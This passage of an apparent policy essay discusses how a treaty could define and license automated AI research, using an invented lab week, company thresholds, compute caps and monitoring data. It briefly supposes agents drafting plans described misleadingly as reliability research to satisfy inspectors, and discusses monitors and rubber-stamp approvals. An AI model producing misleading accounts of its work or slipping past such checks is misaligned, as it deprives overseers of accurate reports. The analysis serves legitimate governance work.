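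The closest legal texts don't define automated AI research either. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps companies comply with the AI Act, lists the capability to automate AI research among the things developers should consider when looking for risks, but doesn't define it. In the United States, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines superintelligence partly by a capacity to enhance its own functions in ways that could escape human control. That definition wouldn't cover a laboratory that used a weaker system to do its research. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty as law, but Article VIII applies to research based on what it achieves, regardless of who or what carries it out.

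### One week at a laboratory

Suppose a team of 12 people at an AI company spends a week improving the software that trains its language models. The staff work 480 hours and their AI agents work 2,880, six times as many. The agents write 54,000 of the 60,000 lines of code that the team merges. They also draw up 40 research plans, each with ten experiments. A person reviews each plan for about three minutes, or two hours in all, and approves every one before the agents run it.

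Each experiment uses 10^19 FLOP, so the 400 experiments use 4 × 10^21 FLOP, about what seven H100s running at full speed could supply in a week. The agents interpret the results themselves and use them to tune the training software. By Friday they have a version that needs 8% less compute to train a model of the same quality, and the team adopts it.

The company also keeps an internal score of its models' general ability, which rose by 24 points over the past year. Before AI contributed much, the score's fastest sustained rate was 14 points a year and its average was 11.

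| Measure or definition | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Share of merged code | 90% from AI, but no level counts as "automated" |
| Anthropic's scale | "Leads" for the coding and experiments, and nowhere fully autonomous |
| OpenAI's "research intern" | Met, if the agents can finish a well-defined task of a few days |
| OpenAI's "High" level (2025) | Probably met |
| OpenAI's "Critical" level (2025) | Not met, without a much greater and sustained speed-up |
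| Google DeepMind's automation level | Not met, because the team still needs its people |
| Anthropic's twofold threshold | Not met at 1.7 times, but met at 2.2 times on the average baseline |
| Beijing red line of 2024 | Not crossed, if three minutes' approval and the team's help count |
| Draft treaty's Article VIII | Probably outside, since an 8% saving is not "dramatic" |

These answers conflict, although nobody disputes the facts, because they rely on different definitions of "automated." If the word means that AI does most of the work, this week counts, since agents did nearly all the coding and ran every experiment. The week doesn't count if "automated" means that people have lost control of the direction, because a person could have rejected any plan.

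Definitions based on the speed of research pose a different problem, because they describe a company's progress over many months and cannot classify a single week's work. If a treaty banned automated research once the rate of progress had doubled, inspectors could show the overall increase but could not identify a particular experiment as the violation, and the laboratory could reply that any single project was ordinary engineering.

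### Approval that takes three minutes

An agreement that permits automated research with human approval would need a standard for approval, or a company could comply by having someone approve the work without reviewing it. Anthropic's experience suggests that careful review will become harder. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Staff responded by building tools to summarise and monitor the agents' work, so the person approving the work often relies on a machine's account of it.

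The trend also began outside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, reported that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, was working on its own for longer periods.

Anthropic's safeguards already rely mostly on software. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering work on the company's most-used internal platform in August. A monitoring program checked every action before it ran, examining more than a billion decisions that month and blocking about one in 47,000. A separate program reviewed activity afterwards, and about 50 of its most urgent cases a week reached a person. This isn't human approval of research in the ordinary sense, though it may well be safer than asking tired employees to approve each step.

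Drafters could require reviewers to spend enough time on each plan to make a decision. If each of the 40 plans in the invented week needed 20 minutes of a qualified person's attention, review would take over 13 hours instead of two, and the company would have to assign more reviewers or run fewer experiments. Inspectors could compare the number of plans with the number of reviewers and check how often reviewers refused or changed one. Time records only show that a document was open, so inspectors would also have to pick an approved plan now and then and ask the person who approved it to explain what it was for.

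### Engineering, data, chips and narrow models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into research and engineering, such as writing code and setting up infrastructure. A company might accept limits on automated research and insist that its agents only do engineering. OpenAI's data would help it make that argument. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output into six phases from an Epoch AI classification (deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating), and high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of that output.

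Output is a poor measure of importance, since a decision to scale up one idea and abandon five others may take only a sentence. Engineering also limits how fast research can go. OpenAI staff said agents were especially good at fixing the company's internal research systems, and one team has stopped holding sessions to help researchers with failed experiments.

The gain follows Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose engineering takes 80% of the time needed for an improvement and research judgement takes 20%. If agents make the engineering ten times faster, the improvement takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, so the laboratory works about 3.6 times as fast. A rule that covered only research in the narrow sense would miss all of this speedup. The 20% spent on research judgement limits the speedup to five times,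 however fast the agents become, and The Next Web reports that human code review is already the constraint at Anthropic.

Preparing data raises a similar question. Suppose the agents in the invented week had written a million worked mathematics problems and trained the next model on them, instead of changing the training software. A rule about training methods would not obviously cover this, although the effect on the model might be larger. The agent that retrained Opus 4.8 for Chen and colleagues also worked only by creating data. Epoch AI's classification puts datasets and code in the same phase, which is a sensible basis for a legal definition. Scher lists reviewing training data among 28 possible checks, but a reviewer would have to recognise unusually good data, and no threshold separates it from ordinary data.

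In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It sped up one part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%. It also simplified an arithmetic circuit that Google planned to use in a future AI chip. The same system therefore did both AI research and hardware design, which drafters might want to treat separately. Chip design is still easier to supervise, because a new chip leaves more evidence than new code does. Scher notes that designers depend on software from a few companies, including Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and that a handful of manufacturers make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could work with the software companies and the manufacturers, and could take finished chips apart to look for forbidden improvements.

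Most proposals would exempt narrow models, such as those that forecast weather or translate documents. Such exemptions need care because research on narrow models can produce methods that also work on general ones. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design underlying current language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation between English and German or French. An exemption for translation research would have covered the project. Drafters could exempt the narrow model and still require the laboratory to report any training method that would work on general models, but the laboratory's own staff would be best able to judge which methods qualify.

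### Four bases for a rule

A treaty could define automated AI research by a list of activities, a limit on computing power, a measured rate of progress or the purpose of the work. The same hypothetical week of research would be treated differently under each definition.

| Basis | Who measures | What an inspector could check | The invented week |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | The laboratory declares its activities | Code, agents' instructions and job records | Covered if the list includes changes to training software |
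| Computing limit | Chips sign the records and inspectors add them up | Totals for each job, site and agent | Outside any limit aimed at large training runs |
| Measured acceleration | The laboratory, or evaluators with access to unreleased models | Test scores, the baseline and the supply of chips | Undecided |
| Purpose | The laboratory explains and reviewers judge | Plans filed in advance, compared with what ran | Covered, unless the laboratory has a convincing permitted aim |

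A list of banned tasks gives inspectors the clearest job of these options. It could forbid agents from changing training software, choosing experiments for general-purpose models or writing training data for them. The automated code screening that Scher proposes would suit such a list, though someone would have to confirm that the screening program checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it. The list would also need updating as methods change.

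Most proposals to limit computing target large training runs, which are easy to limit, but each of the 400 experiments in the hypothetical week would be far below any such threshold. A computing limit needs a different target, such as the computing that runs the agents. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest 10% of users were using more than $7,000 worth. A daily cap of $1,000 per researcher would have left most of the staff unaffected while restricting the heaviest users. Because prices fall, a treaty would have to state the cap in chip-hours and revise it as models become more efficient.

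Computing can also move elsewhere when a rule covers only part of the work, as happened at OpenAI in August 2026. On 7 August the company required its most capable model, Astra, to run in more secure research environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total computing for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2%. A treaty that named particular models or training methods would probably have a similar effect, because the idle chips would still be worth using.

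Measured acceleration is closest to what people fear about automated research, but it is the hardest measure to write into law. METR's access at Anthropic shows that outsiders can attempt the measurement, and a government would presumably see what Anthropic kept from the public. But the result depends on which quantity the treaty specifies, as Cotra's reasoning illustrates.

Cotra's estimate starts from two sources of growth in capability, more chips and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and the supply of chips grows as before, methods must improve three times as fast for total progress to double (1 + 3 = 4, against 1 + 1 = 2). Methods depend on researchers and on computing for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing does not increase, output grows with the square root of labour, so a threefold gain requires nine times the labour. Cotra uses a range of two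 to three times for methods, which gives four to nine times for labour. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, she guesses that doubling progress may now take about ten times the labour.

That estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported informally, but self-reports vary widely. METR surveyed 349 technical workers and found a median reported increase of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and warned that even this might be too high. If a treaty set its limit at "twice as fast" without specifying whether it applied to progress, methods or labour, a laboratory could be at twice the old rate on one reading and ten times on another.

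A more objective score might avoid some of this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text in data it has not seen. Lower scores are better. On OpenAI's scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's recent models have scored below 0.8. Inspectors could run the test themselves on secret text, and the score would reflect gains from better methods, which a count of FLOP misses.

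In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the proposal but objects that perplexity covers only the first stage of training. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart, because most of the company's progress in between came from later stages. A treaty that relied on perplexity would have detected almost nothing during that period. Companies also divide text into pieces differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

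A test of purpose avoids these measurement problems but requires inspectors to judge intentions, and agents write much of the evidence for those. In the hypothetical week, a model drafted the 40 plans, including their stated aims, and a person spent three minutes reading each one. If the laboratory told its agents to describe their work as reliability research, the files would be consistent without anyone on the staff having to write a false sentence.

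### A broad definition with licences

Drafters could respond to these gaps by defining automated AI research broadly and requiring laboratories to hold a licence for it. The definition could cover any use of AI to propose, write, run or judge changes to the training, data or operation of a general-purpose model. The licence would set conditions on the number of agents, the models they use, the records they keep and the time people spend on approvals.

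The main argument for this is that a laboratory could no longer avoid the restrictions by choosing a convenient label. The invented week would need a licence whether the company called it engineering, research or maintenance. Moving chips from a restricted model to another one would not avoid them either, because the definition covers both. The licensing body would also receive regular information about automation, which governments now get mostly when a company chooses to publish it. OpenAI has itself argued that the law should require companies to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. A licence can also change faster than a treaty, so if agents became much better at research, the body could lower the number allowed without reopening the definition.

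Unlike a ban, a licence could also set conditions, such as a minimum share of AI research and development computing for safety work. Anthropic reported that in one week of July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and about 12% of the AI-driven part. The laboratory's own classification of safety work would need checking.

The first argument against the definition is that it could cover too many changes for officials to review carefully. The Next Web reported that by mid-2026 Claude Code was making about 2.6 million changes a week to public software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If only one in a thousand touched the training or operation of a general-purpose model, the definition would cover 2,600 changes a week, counting only one company's tool and public projects. Officials who had to approve that many would soon spend about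 three minutes on each.

Large companies could handle the paperwork more easily than universities and small firms, so licensing might protect the laboratories that worry governments most. A wide definition backed by criminal penalties would also frighten people whose work is harmless. Scher guesses that a ban on specified research would cut frontier AI effort to 1–10% of its former level, although he calls the figure speculative. The same fear would discourage a student from asking a chatbot to fix a small training script, unless the text plainly excluded such cases.

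Most of these objections weaken if the licence applies to organisations rather than individual changes. A company above a certain size, measured by its chips and the capability of the models it can use, would hold one licence for all its automated research and report totals under it. Everyone else would remain subject to the treaty's ordinary prohibitions. Small groups with a few chips and a capable model would not need a licence, but no licensing body would find them anyway. The seven H100s in the hypothetical week would be enough for such a group, though it would also need computing power for the agents and a larger run to confirm that an 8% saving holds at scale.

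Requiring a licence does not determine who issues it. If each government licensed its own laboratories, a defence ministry could secretly get permission from officials of its own state to automate AI research, even under a definition that fully covered its work. A joint body could refuse permission, but it would first have to learn enough about the ministry's project to assess it.
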